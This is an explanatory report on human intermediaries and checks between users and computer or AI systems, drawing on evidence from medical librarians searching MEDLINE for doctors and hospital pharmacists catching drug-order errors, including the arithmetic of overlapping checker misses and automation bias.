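# Specialist intermediaries between users and AI systems: what they catch and what is lost without them

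## Who stands between users and AI systems, and what they can check

A specialist intermediary is a person or team whose job is to operate a computer system for an end user, the person who wants the result. The end user might be a doctor who needs articles on a rare drug reaction or an investor who wants to sell shares. For decades this was a normal way to use a complicated system, since learning one could take months and few end users had the time. As interfaces got easier to use, many end users moved to direct access, which means using the system without a specialist. AI models that take requests in ordinary language have pushed this shift much further.

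Employers hired intermediaries to make the system work and mostly judged them on that. But people who handle others' requests all day also see some that make no sense and, occasionally, one that nobody should carry out. It is harder to tell how many of these requests they stopped, because they can also miss some. Intermediaries can also slow everyone down and add errors of their own.

With AI systems the job comes in four main forms. An integrator is a business or engineer that builds an AI model into a product or workflow for others to use, such as the firm that adds a chat assistant to a furniture shop's website. A prompt specialist writes and tests the instructions for an AI model on behalf of others. At an insurer, this might be the employee who finds the wording that gets a model to draft readable claim letters without promising anyone money. An analyst interprets a system's output before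 someone else acts on it, like the bank employee who looks at a payment that the fraud software has flagged and decides whether the branch should freeze the account. An operator runs a system for others, and the travel agent at an airline booking terminal is the familiar case. (Some AI companies use "operator" for a business that builds on their model. In the terms above, that business is an integrator.)

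*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) maps the companies between a model's maker and its users. In its account, user-facing firms often add their own prompt guidelines or safety settings to a model that someone else built. The paper uses the word "intermediaries" only for a different group, the suppliers of services such as data labelling and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model for a narrower task), who typically have no direct contact with end users.

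What an intermediary can check depends on when they see the request. An operator or analyst handles one case at a time and can ask about it. An integrator or prompt specialist does most of the work beforehand, for thousands of requests they will never read. Most of their checking therefore has to be done by software checks, which are rules, limits or warnings inside the system that do part of what an intermediary did.

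### Users, auditors and appointed overseers

Other people oversee AI systems without being intermediaries. The closest to an intermediary is the end user who approves the steps of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps with little direction. For example, when the agent is about to delete a folder, the user clicks yes or no. No second person checks the step, and a user who has already clicked yes forty times that morning may approve it without checking.

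*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes the difference precise by borrowing from computability theory, where an abstract machine can pause for an answer from an "oracle". In the paper, the human is the oracle. In trivial monitoring, the human can halt the machine but cannot otherwise change what it computes. In endpoint action, the human answers one question that affects the result, and the process then ends. In involved interaction, the human and machine pass work back and forth with no fixed limit. In the paper's example of a route planner, the driver may accept or reject a single route, pick one from several, or work through the whole trip with the machine, including where and when to travel and how many stops to make.

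Clicking yes or no on an agent's next step is near the trivial end of this scale, while a travel agent trying one connection after another at a terminal is a highly involved interaction. Chiodo and colleagues see the most potential for safety in involved setups, but these also make it harder to say afterwards who was responsible for a bad result.

An outside auditor examines a system, or a sample of its outputs, and reports to someone else, but does not review individual requests before they go through. An overseer appointed by law is assigned to check the system, as with the high-risk systems that the EU's AI Act places under human oversight.

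*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. It adds that oversight "does not arise incidentally". An organisation has to designate the overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. This is very different from the work of intermediaries, whose checking often came incidentally with the job. Read strictly, the definition excludes a travel agent who points out that nobody can change planes in twenty minutes. It seems too narrow as an account of who stops errors, but it is more useful as a warning, because an organisation can easily drop a check that it never assigned to anyone.

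Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects single outputs before they do harm, systemic oversight looks at patterns over many tasks and leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. An analyst who corrects a faulty output is doing real-time oversight, and contributes to systemic oversight by complaining to the developer about the tenth such output. In their framework, one person can be both user and overseer, so an intermediary may also be the appointed overseer.

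### The facilitator of 1980

The intermediary's job is much older than AI models. In June 1980, researchers met in Austria to discuss decision support systems, interactive programs that help managers use data and models on problems with no standard solution. In the proceedings, Fick and Sprague's *Decision Support Systems* (1980), Ralph Sprague's paper describes the roles involved. "Toolsmiths" would make the basic software, builders would assemble it into a system for a particular decision, and managers would use the result. A few enlightened users might build their own systems, but Sprague wrote that "most users will need (or want) a 'facilitator'", someone who knew both the problem area and the computer.

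Sprague attributed this to the technology of the time and the attitudes of many managers. He described the facilitator as a practical necessity and did not claim that the role was a safeguard. Fick and Sprague come closer to describing a safeguard in their editors' introduction. They observed that managers in a complex situation often do not know what they want, so the specialist has to build something small, watch the manager use it and try again. They also thought the specialist had to judge whether computer support was appropriate at all, and should be ready to recommend ending the project.

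The same paper by Sprague also gives a counterexample, in which an end user who knew the area and had a usable interface did not need an expert to find the answer for him. A police sergeant in Santa Clara County, California, used an experimental map display to redraw patrol beats, calling up data on each zone and trying out alternatives. His beats were better than those produced by a later experiment that applied linear programming, a standard mathematical method for finding the best allocation, to the same problem.

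### Five things an intermediary can do

Suppose a sales manager asks a database specialist for a list of the customers the company lost last year. Some cancelled, some stopped buying without saying so, and some merged with another customer, so the specialist asks which of these count as lost. This is the first chance to catch a mistake, and the manager may realize that the real question was about prices. The specialist then puts the request into a form the system handles well, leaving out duplicate accounts and test records that the manager has never heard of. Finally, the specialist checks the output. If the list has 4,000 names and the company has 5,000 customers, the specialist looks for the error before anyone shows the figure to the board.

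The remaining two functions are refusing and reporting. If the manager now wants the home addresses of everyone who complained to the regulator, the specialist can decline to run the search. The specialist can also report the request to the privacy officer, or report the faulty table to the people who maintain the database so that the next user does not have the same problem.

Clarifying a request and translating it are easy to leave out of an account of oversight because they happen before the system produces anything, and because there is no error to find when they work.

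Refusing and reporting take more than skill. Chiodo and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must understand the system, have the self-control to act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene, and have intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. Intermediaries usually understand the system, since that understanding is what they sell. They are less certain to have the power to intervene, because the person making the request is often their customer or boss. Their intentions may not match the purpose of the oversight if their pay depends on getting requests through. An intermediary who has the responsibility but no power may become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", the human who absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

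### Why so few people counted

Employers budgeted for this work as labour, recording salaries and the number of searches run or orders entered, but not the mistakes that intermediaries prevented. In *The Invisible World of Intermediaries*, Ehrlich and Cash (1999) studied librarians and customer support analysts and found that their expertise was often invisible to customers, the organisation and even their own managers. *A Web on the Wind*, an essay on invisible work, argues that extreme division of labour hides work from everyone except the people who do it, and that even they do not always know what their expertise consists of.

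Ehrlich and Cash concluded that end-user access does not make these services unnecessary. Their observations support the claim that the expertise existed, but don't establish how often it caught errors. When the work is invisible and its catches are uncounted, a manager can cut the job without noticing a loss, and a defender of the job can credit it with catches that nobody recorded.

### The arithmetic of a check

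Ideally, we would know the interception rate, which is the share of errors or misuses reaching a check that the check stops. Even that would not be enough to determine what an organisation loses when the specialist is gone, as an invented example shows.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 orders, 60 are wrong. A specialist catches 45 of the 60, an interception rate of 75%, and misses 15. A software check catches 40 and misses 20. If the misses are independent, meaning that the software is no more likely to miss an error the specialist missed than any other error, it catches two thirds of the specialist's 15 misses, and 5 wrong orders get past both checks (60 × 1/4 × 1/3). If the software catches only errors that the specialist would also catch, all 15 get through.

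| Checks in place | Errors left, independent misses | Errors left, software catches only what the specialist would |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Specialist only | 15 | 15 |
| Software only | 20 | 20 |
| Both | 5 | 15 |

If the specialist is removed and the software keeps running, the number of errors that get through rises from 5 to 20 when the specialist's and the software's misses are independent, and from 15 to 20 when they overlap. So a specialist with the same 75% interception rate was preventing either 15 or 5 errors that the software would have let through.

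These two results follow from a general rule, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) applies to AI models that check other models. The share of errors that two checkers both miss is at most the better checker's miss rate. It is at least the product of their miss rates, unless their errors are anti-correlated, meaning that each tends to catch what the other misses. In the example, two checkers that never missed the same error would let nothing through.

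Real checkers share some blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors, and all the systems combined caught 93. If the eleven systems on Litvak's list had missed errors independently, we would expect far less than one error to escape them all, based on the product of their miss rates. Seven escaped, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper.

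Shared blind spots are probably worst where one model checks the work of a closely related model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when AI systems write and review code, two checkers with the same blind spots miss about as much together as either does alone. A human specialist has a different background and should share fewer of the AI's blind spots, though some cases are hard for both. In breast screening, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that lesions radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

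The example so far counts only catches, but checks also produce false alarms, where they stop or change sound requests or outputs. Say the specialist queries 47 of the 940 sound orders and the software puts a warning on 188 of them. More than four in five of the software's warnings are then false, and people who see that many false warnings will start clicking past the real ones. At ten minutes each, the specialist's 92 queries add more than fifteen hours of waiting in total.

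The specialist may also introduce errors, for instance when retyping orders. If the specialist garbles 10 correct orders, 25 wrong orders leave the desk instead of 15, and the net reduction in errors falls from 45 to 35. If the specialist garbles 45, which is fewer than one in twenty of the correct orders, the net reduction is zero.

A study therefore needs to count false alarms as well as catches. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and acknowledges this. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both for an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The program found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. It also flagged 316 problems in 60 papers, and researchers who reviewed them confirmed 263 as genuine.

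### Reasons to doubt that a person in between catches much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. It is the most direct objection to relying on intermediaries, because they spend all day with the machine. Skitka measured it in *Automation*, a report to NASA, with 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that announced events needing a response. The aid failed to announce six events out of a hundred, and students with the aid responded correctly to those six 65% of the time, against 97% for students without it. Missing a problem because the machine gave no alert is called an error of omission. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its instructions on about four of the six occasions when their instruments contradicted it, although they knew that the instruments were always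 right and that the aid could be wrong.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it, so people who trust an imperfect aid too readily can still outperform careful people working alone.

A second experiment in Skitka's report is more relevant to intermediaries because it tested whether working with another person reduces errors. The 48 pairs made about as many errors of omission and commission as the 48 people working alone. Telling participants that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference either. Teaching them about automation bias reduced errors of commission from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but not errors of omission.

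Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that very experienced readers rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the share for inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures show how far an expert's judgement can move, but they are a poor guide to error rates in a clinic, because the researchers made up the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong after a run of ten correct ones.

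The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

People also err by failing to take correct advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked West Point cadets and young members of the public to identify aircraft, then showed them advice and let them change their answers. Members of the public switched to wrong advice from an algorithm in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%, but both groups failed to take correct advice in about 45% of trials. The measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Still, a checker who overrides good output produces false alarms, and whatever made the cadets less gullible did not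 reduce that kind of error.

The other classic objection comes from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes industrial process plants where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

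Taking over is no easier, because manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer be good at manual control, and usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator is also asked to confirm that the computer's decisions are right, even though the company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than the operator does. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She also noted a concern that the first monitors of automated plants were relying on skills from their earlier manual work, which later generations would not have.

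Bainbridge's argument applies less to an intermediary who still works the system by hand. Her paradox was that automation leaves the operator with a task that only someone in active control can do, and a travel agent who builds itineraries is in active control and practices every day. The argument applies fully once software does the work and the specialist stays on to approve the results. Jobs that turn an operator into a reviewer of AI output are moving toward that arrangement.

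The experiments give reasons to expect little from an intermediary, but a simulator is very different from a pharmacy or a trading desk. The value of specialists in real workplaces has to be judged from each occupation's record. That means weighing what specialists caught against the false alarms, delays and errors they introduced, and finding out what changed when end users got direct access and what, if anything, replaced the specialists' check.

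## Librarians who searched medical databases for doctors

Researchers gave doctors and medical librarians the same questions and counted the relevant articles each found. Most occupations lack such a comparison, which makes medical librarians a useful first case.

The US National Library of Medicine put MEDLINE, an index of articles in biomedical journals, online in 1971. *Organizing Electronic Information to Serve the Needs of Health Practitioners and Consumers* (Lacroix and Backus, 2006) reports that using it required a leased telecommunications line and three weeks of training, so at first doctors reached it only through librarians. Doctors still looked up simple questions in the printed index and took longer or more complicated ones to the library.

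### How a librarian ran a search

*An Evaluation of Interactive Boolean and Natural Language Searching* (Hersh and Hickam, 1995) reprints questions that doctors at an Oregon clinic typed into a computer. One doctor with a pregnant patient wanted articles on beta-blockers (drugs that slow the heart) for thyrotoxicosis, an illness caused by too much thyroid hormone.

A librarian with this question would start by interviewing the doctor, who might be choosing a drug for the mother or worrying about what a drug she already takes will do to the baby. The doctor might want one good review before the afternoon clinic, or everything in print. *Technology mediator*, an article on the changing job of hospital librarians, describes the interview as listening to someone explain what they need and then matching that need to a source. Doctors did not always explain much. At the Oregon clinic, they had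 to type a description of the patient and the question into the computer before they could search, and many typed fewer than three words for each.

The librarian then looked up the index terms in the Medical Subject Headings, the fixed vocabulary that indexers at the National Library of Medicine use to label articles. These terms are often not the words a doctor would use. The librarian joined them with AND and OR. For the thyroid question, the search might be (hyperthyroidism OR thyrotoxicosis) AND (beta-blockers OR propranolol) AND pregnancy. A librarian who forgot a synonym would miss articles, and leaving out pregnancy would bring in many articles about other patients.

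The librarian typed the search in a command language, checked the results, and changed the terms if the list was too long or off the subject. Finally, they removed the irrelevant references and got copies of the useful articles from the library's own shelves or from another library.

Librarians clarified requests, translated them and checked the output, which are three of the five things an intermediary can do. They rarely had to refuse a request, since few requests for articles are dangerous. They could also report problems. *Technology mediator* describes a project in which the reference librarian carried requests between clinicians and the library's systems staff, because the two groups got much less done when they talked directly.

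*Developing a code of practice for literature searching in health sciences* notes that libraries had run online searches for others for more than forty years without a standard for carrying out searches, training searchers or judging the results. Doctors therefore had little to help them tell a thorough search from a careless one. Four Canadian librarians began work on a standard in 2014.

### Doctors start searching for themselves

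Donald Lindberg became director of the National Library of Medicine in 1984 and wanted doctors to have direct access, so in 1986 the library released Grateful Med, a program for personal computers. It cost $25 to $30, plus two or three dollars a search. Users filled in lines on a screen for the author, title or subject, and the program turned these into commands. If the user marked some results as relevant, the library's system did a small part of the librarian's job by suggesting index terms for a better search.

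*Grateful Med* (Dorsch, Faughnan and Humphreys) reports that the number of individuals with a logon code for the library's system rose from 630 in 1985 to at least 9,000 in 1987. Some librarians worried about losing status and interesting work, and doubted that doctors could put together a good search. Many others promoted the Grateful Med program and taught doctors to use it.

Not everyone who could search directly did so. In rural hospitals with a single suitable computer, medical records staff or education coordinators often ran searches for their colleagues, so these hospitals still had intermediaries, but without a librarian's training. Elsewhere, some doctors gave up searching. *Use of a multi-application computer workstation* (1994) cites one study in which a third of early adopters had stopped after three years because searching was difficult and slow and the results often did not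 meet their needs.

The larger change came in June 1997, when the library made MEDLINE free on the web through PubMed. Before then, users had to register and pay, according to Tufts University's *happy 20th birthday pubmed* (2016). Users ran about 2 million PubMed searches in June 1997 and 3.5 million a day in April 2015. Lacroix and Backus give 7 million searches for all of 1997 and 2.7 million a day for 2004.

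In the library's 2005 survey of PubMed users, 46% said they were visiting as researchers, 20% as physicians and only 2% as librarians. Librarians could not plausibly have run the millions of searches made each day. Most of those searches would probably not have happened if users had been unable to search on their own, and any loss in quality has to be weighed against that.

### The McMaster comparison

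In *How good are clinical MEDLINE searches* (1990), McKibbon, Haynes and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada tested whether the librarians were right to doubt the doctors. The researchers gave doctors and trainees at a 300-bed teaching hospital a two-hour class and an hour of practice, and then free use of Grateful Med. The doctors searched where they worked, including on the wards, in intensive care and in the emergency room.

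The researchers picked 104 of these novice searches at random. They gave each question to one of 13 clinicians with search experience and to one of three librarians, who searched independently. Expert clinicians then rated the relevance of the articles on a seven-point scale.

The study measured recall, the share of all relevant articles that a search finds, and precision, the share of the articles found that are relevant. If 20 articles are relevant and a search returns 10, of which 8 are relevant, its recall is 40% and its precision is 80%. A search can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, returning the entire database gives perfect recall but very low precision.

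Nobody knew how many relevant articles MEDLINE held on each question, so McKibbon and colleagues used as the total all the relevant articles that any of the three searches had found. This overstates every searcher's recall, because the total leaves out any relevant article that all three missed.

Librarians beat the novices on both recall and precision. Against experienced clinicians they had no advantage in recall, although their precision was better. So doctors with enough practice could apparently find as many relevant articles as a librarian, but had to sort through more irrelevant ones. (The 13 experienced clinicians may have been unusually keen on searching. Doctors who hated it had presumably not become experienced.)

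Only 20% of the relevant articles turned up in more than one of the three searches. Out of every 100 relevant articles, then, 80 appeared in one search only and 20 appeared in two or three, which makes 120 to 140 finds in total, or 40 to 47 per search on average. The average search therefore missed more than half of what the three found together. The librarians did better than average, but if they and the experienced clinicians found equal numbers, neither group can have found more than 60 of the 100, even if the novices found none.

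The searches may have missed more relevant articles than the study's measure counted. If the three searches had been equally good and their misses independent, an overlap of 20% would mean that each search found about a fifth of all the relevant articles in MEDLINE, and that all three together found slightly less than half. This is only a rough estimate, because the searches weren't equally good.

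This suggests that a librarian is a weak check if the doctor wants everything on a subject, but that a second search is very worthwhile, because most of what the second searcher finds will be new. A doctor who searched and then asked a librarian would have done much better than a doctor who did either one alone, though a second search by another experienced clinician would also have added a lot.

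The librarians in the comparison received a question that the novice had already framed. The study therefore measured how well they translated the question and searched, but not whether they could find out in an interview that the doctor had asked the wrong question.

It did avoid a problem that affected other work from the period. *Use of a multi-application computer workstation* points out that many researchers defined a good search as one that resembled an expert's, usually a medical librarian's. That definition almost guarantees that librarians will score well. Doctors' satisfaction is no better a measure, because people are often happy with poor search results. They can see the irrelevant articles a search retrieved, but they can't tell which relevant ones it missed.

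### Software that takes ordinary words

Other researchers tried to make the index terms and the ANDs and ORs unnecessary. A natural-language system lets the user type a phrase and ranks documents by how well they match it. Hersh and Hickam summarise a 1994 study of one such commercial system for MEDLINE, in which novices using the system did about as well as more experienced searchers using the traditional method. In another 1994 study, expert searchers of the legal database WESTLAW got better results with natural language than with traditional searching.

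The ranking in one of Hersh and Hickam's own systems is simple enough to write down. The weight of a word in a document is

(log(N/n) + 1) × (log f + 1)

where N is the number of documents in the database, n is the number that contain the word, and f is how often the word appears in this document. A rare word like "thrombocytosis" therefore counts for more than a common one like "treatment". The system adds up the weights of the words that the document shares with the query, and puts the documents with the highest totals first.

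A second system, SAPHIRE, also handled synonyms. It recognised about 130,000 medical concepts and treated "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" as the same concept. Matching synonyms in this way is much of what a librarian does when choosing index terms.

Hersh and Hickam had 21 senior medical students use these two systems and a traditional one to search a medical textbook for answers to 106 questions from real doctors. They found no statistically significant difference in recall or precision among the three. The students apparently didn't need AND and OR, but the synonyms didn't clearly help them. No librarians took part and a textbook is much smaller than MEDLINE, so the trial is weaker evidence about replacing librarians than the 1994 study.

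Some librarians moved from running searches to writing searches for others to run. By 2006, as Lacroix and Backus describe, reference librarians at the National Library of Medicine maintained nearly 1,000 ready-made PubMed searches for MedlinePlus, its health website for the public, and tuned each one to return fewer than 100 current articles. A patient who clicks on one of these links runs a search with terms a librarian chose, without meeting the librarian.

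### The death of Ellen Roche

A few good articles may be enough to answer an everyday clinical question, and missing the rest does little harm. Recall matters much more when somebody is about to give a drug to healthy people.

Ellen Roche was a healthy 24-year-old laboratory technician who volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University in 2001. The researchers wanted to learn how healthy lungs keep their airways open. Roche was the third volunteer to inhale hexamethonium, a drug doctors had used to treat high blood pressure in the 1950s and 1960s. She developed a cough, her lungs and kidneys failed, and she died on June 2, about a month after inhaling the drug.

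The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had searched PubMed and consulted current textbooks. He cited four studies in which 20 people had inhaled hexamethonium with no reported harm. He did not cite the reports from the 1950s and early 1960s of lung damage in patients who had taken the drug. The university's ethics board relied on what he submitted and did not search for more.

In a July letter to the university, the federal Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that the researchers and the board had failed to obtain published literature on a known association between hexamethonium and lung toxicity. It described the evidence as "readily available via routine MEDLINE and Internet database searches" and noted that recent lung pathology textbooks also included it.

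*1966 and all that* (McLellan, 2001), a news report in *The Lancet*, made the search sound harder. PubMed went back only to the mid-1960s. References from roughly 1958 to 1965 were in a separate database, OLDMEDLINE, which most librarians knew about but many researchers may not have. Searchers had to use the printed index for anything earlier.

Both accounts can be right, because later articles in MEDLINE discussed the problem and led back to the older reports. Kotzin (2001), a medical librarian by training who headed a division of the National Library of Medicine, showed this by running the search himself in December. He typed "hexamethonium" and "lung" into a system that covered both databases and got 159 references. Two of the 157 from MEDLINE stood out: a 1970 article on lung complications of drug treatment and a 1979 article on chronic lung disease. The other two references came from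 OLDMEDLINE, and one was a 1962 paper with the phrase "hexamethonium lung" in its title. Replacing "lung" with "pulmonary" found a useful article from 1959.

Adding the word "human" to a search is a good way to exclude animal studies from MEDLINE, but in his example it would have removed all the OLDMEDLINE results, because indexers before 1966 did not have to use that term.

A librarian would probably have found the reports. Kotzin thought that a trained librarian would likely have found clear evidence of the danger. Quint (2001) reports in *The Blame Game*, an editorial in a magazine for professional searchers, that medical librarians who tested the same files afterwards quickly found relevant literature. Both had some stake in the answer, and everyone who searched after Roche's death knew what they were looking for. Still, "lung" is an obvious word to try for a drug that people are going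 to inhale, so hindsight explains only part of their success.

But Kotzin also thought that a fairly simple search by someone with less training would have found enough to raise suspicion. The case is therefore good evidence that this search was inadequate, but weaker evidence that an adequate one required a librarian.

Finding the reports might not have saved Roche. An internal and an external panel reviewed the case, and neither thought that the older literature would have stopped the trial. No search could have found one of the warnings, because researchers in a 1978 study had left a volunteer's possible reaction to inhaled hexamethonium out of their published results.

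Other checks also failed. The first volunteer in the Johns Hopkins study had a cough, shortness of breath and reduced lung function for eight days. The Office for Human Research Protections found that the researchers did not report this promptly and gave the drug to more people before the symptoms had gone away. The ethics board had not reviewed the study at a properly convened meeting. A senior adviser at the US Food and Drug Administration told Bren (2001) that the researchers should have consulted the agency, which would have reviewed the toxicity data.

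The government suspended nearly all federally funded human research at Johns Hopkins and reinstated most of it three days later. The university promised more ethics boards and better training, and added medical librarians to the committee drafting rules for literature searches. This gave librarians a formal role in the process that they did not have when Togias ran his search.

Quint argued that database producers would instead have to build systems that found the right articles for people who didn't know how articles had been indexed. To reach the earliest articles, a searcher had to know that the index had once filed hexamethonium under "Methonium Compounds". She thought it was hopeless to teach such things to every doctor, and that doctors would never go back to asking a librarian each time. The National Library of Medicine was by then considering making OLDMEDLINE available through PubMed,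 which would remove one of the traps for everyone.

Librarians continued to run searches for other people. *Evaluation of hospital staff’s perceived quality of librarian-mediated literature searching services* calls this one of the key services health librarians provide, though one under pressure from tight budgets and the belief that the internet has made librarians unnecessary.

### AI search and invented references

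AI models come closer to what Quint asked for. A model can take a doctor's question in ordinary words, suggest synonyms and outdated index terms, run a series of searches and sort the results. It can also respond with a clarifying question. Without one, it has only what the user typed, and lay users often leave out facts that a medical chatbot needs.

AI models also introduced an error that MEDLINE searches did not have. A librarian might miss an important article, but every reference on the printout came from a record in the database. A language model that writes references from memory can cite an article that does not exist, with a believable title, real researchers as authors and a real journal. Recall and precision were not designed for this error. An invented reference lowers precision just as an irrelevant article does, but it does more harm if a doctor trusts the claim attached to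 it and never looks up the reference.

Connecting the model to a database helps because the software can then restrict references to records that exist. A software check can also look up each reference and reject any without a match. Neither step guarantees that a real article supports the model's claims about it, so somebody still has to read the article.

Missing articles are harder to catch, because there is nothing on the list to look up. Like people, AI checkers can have trouble noticing omissions. In Litvak's test of AI peer review, the seven planted errors that escaped every system were all omissions. Togias's references were real, so his list would have passed a check for invented ones. Finding what was missing required another search, with different terms or in an older database.

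## Clerks and pharmacists behind hospital drug orders

Unlike medical librarians, who rarely had a reason to refuse a request, hospital pharmacists hold up drug orders every day. Researchers have counted many of the errors pharmacists stop, and have measured what changed when doctors began typing orders into a computer themselves.

### The route of a paper order

*The Epidemiology of Prescribing Errors* (Bobb, Gleason and colleagues, 2004) describes how paper orders worked in early 2002 at Northwestern Memorial, a 700-bed teaching hospital in Chicago. A doctor wrote the order by hand. If the doctor phoned instead, a nurse wrote it down and the doctor countersigned within 24 hours. Except in emergencies, a pharmacist reviewed the order and typed it into the pharmacy's computer before anyone dispensed the drug. In many hospitals, a ward clerk also copied the order onto the list that nurses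 worked from and sent the pharmacy its copy of the form. A nurse then gave the patient the drug.

One order at Northwestern was for 240 mg a day of diltiazem, a heart drug, and did not specify the slow-release form. That dose in the ordinary form can make blood pressure fall dangerously. A clerk might query a missing dose or an unreadable word, but would have little reason to query this order. A pharmacist would know that diltiazem comes in two forms and could call the doctor. If the pharmacist missed the error, it could still be caught by the nurse, or by a patient who noticed that the pill looked different from the ones at home.

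Everyone who copied an order could also introduce an error. Computerised order entry, in which doctors type orders into a system that sends them to the pharmacy, removed most of the copying.

| Step on paper | Who could notice a mistake | After computerised order entry |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor writes the order | Doctor | Doctor types it, and software may demand missing details or show warnings |
| Clerk or nurse copies it | Clerk or nurse | Gone |
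| Pharmacist reviews it and types it in | Pharmacist, helped by the pharmacy's software | Review stays, and retyping goes if the systems are linked |
| Nurse gives the drug | Nurse or patient | Stays |

Doctors therefore took over the clerk's part of the work, while the pharmacist kept the power to stop an order. Berger and Kichak (2004), in *Computerized Physician Order Entry*, cite an estimate that typing orders took up 5% of a trainee doctor's working week, and report that Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles withdrew its new order-entry system in January 2003 after almost the entire medical staff protested. Kazemi, Fors and colleagues (2010), in *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, suggest having nurses help enter the orders, which would bring back an intermediary.

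### A week of intercepted orders

Bobb and colleagues asked Northwestern's 44 staff pharmacists to save every order with a prescribing error they had to correct during one week. Of 17,808 orders, 1,111 (6.2%) contained an error that at least two reviewers confirmed. The researchers judged that 769 would probably have done no harm, 214 would have called for extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm, and 128 would probably have harmed the patient.

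Almost two thirds of the errors happened on admission, when the hospital often had a poor record of what the patient took at home. One doctor ordered 200 mg of the HIV drug ritonavir twice a day for a patient who had been taking 400 mg. Another ordered the cancer drug carmustine, and the pharmacist found out that the patient should get it only if they couldn't swallow another drug on the same order. Nothing was wrong with the carmustine order as written, but the pharmacist had to find out what the doctor meant, much as a librarian does in an interview.

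The study shows how many errors pharmacists caught, but not what share of all errors they caught, because nobody reviewed the other 16,697 orders for errors they had missed. The pharmacists knew the count would reflect on their work, which may have made them more alert that week. They also had help from the pharmacy's computer, which checked for allergies and drug interactions.

In a study at an academic children's hospital, pharmacists reviewed all medication orders and stopped 78% of the potentially harmful prescribing errors. They stopped none of the errors that staff made when giving the drug, because by then the order had left the pharmacy. These administration errors made up half of all the potentially harmful errors, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Prevention of pediatric medication errors by hospital pharmacists*. If the other half were all prescribing errors, the pharmacists stopped about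 39% of the total. Computerised order entry would probably not have prevented the administration errors either.

### How much of this software could do

Bobb and colleagues also rated whether order entry would have prevented each error the pharmacists had caught, and thought a basic system would probably have prevented 64% of them. It could reject an order with no dose, for example, and nobody would have to decipher handwriting.

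But the software was much better at preventing harmless errors than dangerous ones. The researchers expected a basic system to prevent only 103 of the 342 errors that called for monitoring or would probably have caused harm. In a single week, pharmacists caught the other 239, which basic software probably would have missed. More advanced software, which adjusts a dose for the patient's kidney function or other conditions, might have prevented 156 of those. No system then available was likely to prevent the remaining 83, often because the necessary information was not in a computer. Of the errors that arose because nobody knew enough about the patient, the researchers rated 68% as unlikely to be preventable by software.

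These ratings are the opinions of pharmacists who were helping to design the hospital's own order-entry system. They are still useful because they estimate how much two checks overlap, and the value of keeping both depends on that overlap.

Trials in Boston measured the effect of ordering software. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (1998) compared six months of paper ordering in six hospital units with nine months of computerised ordering in the same units. The researchers counted serious errors that nobody caught before they reached the patient and that caused injury or could have. These fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day).

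The figure for paper orders covered errors that pharmacists and nurses had missed, so the software seems to have prevented many such errors. A hospital that kept its paper forms out of loyalty to the human check would have been worse off.

Most of the improvement was in near misses, errors that could have injured someone but did not. These fell by 84%, from 5.99 to 0.98 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable injuries fell by only 17%, from 4.69 to 3.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.37). Berger and Kichak note that 42% of the preventable injuries came from poor judgement in combining sedatives, which the program could not have stopped.

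During the computerised phase of the trial, researchers also randomly assigned half the units to add a team intervention that changed how pharmacists worked. Those units did no better than the units that had only the software. This is evidence against assuming that more human involvement always makes care safer, but it doesn't show that pharmacists were useless, because no unit lost its pharmacists.

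### Four periods and a potassium problem

Bates, Teich and colleagues (1999), in *The impact of computerized physician order entry on medication error prevention*, followed three medical units in one hospital for several weeks in each of four years. Physicians wrote orders on paper in the first period and used more sophisticated software in each later one. The table gives rates per 1,000 patient-days.

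| Period | Errors other than missed doses | Dose errors | Potential injuries that staff intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 (paper) | 142 | 47.5 | 15.8 |
| 1993 | 51.2 | 34.3 | 31.3 |
| 1995 | 74.0 | 63.9 | 59.4 |
| 1997 | 26.6 | 21.3 | 0.5 |

Over the whole study, medication errors other than missed doses fell by 81%. Errors in how often to give a drug fell from 25.2 to 2.1, and orders for a drug to which the patient had a recorded allergy fell from 5.9 to zero. Software is very good at this kind of check, which only requires comparing an order with a rule or a list.

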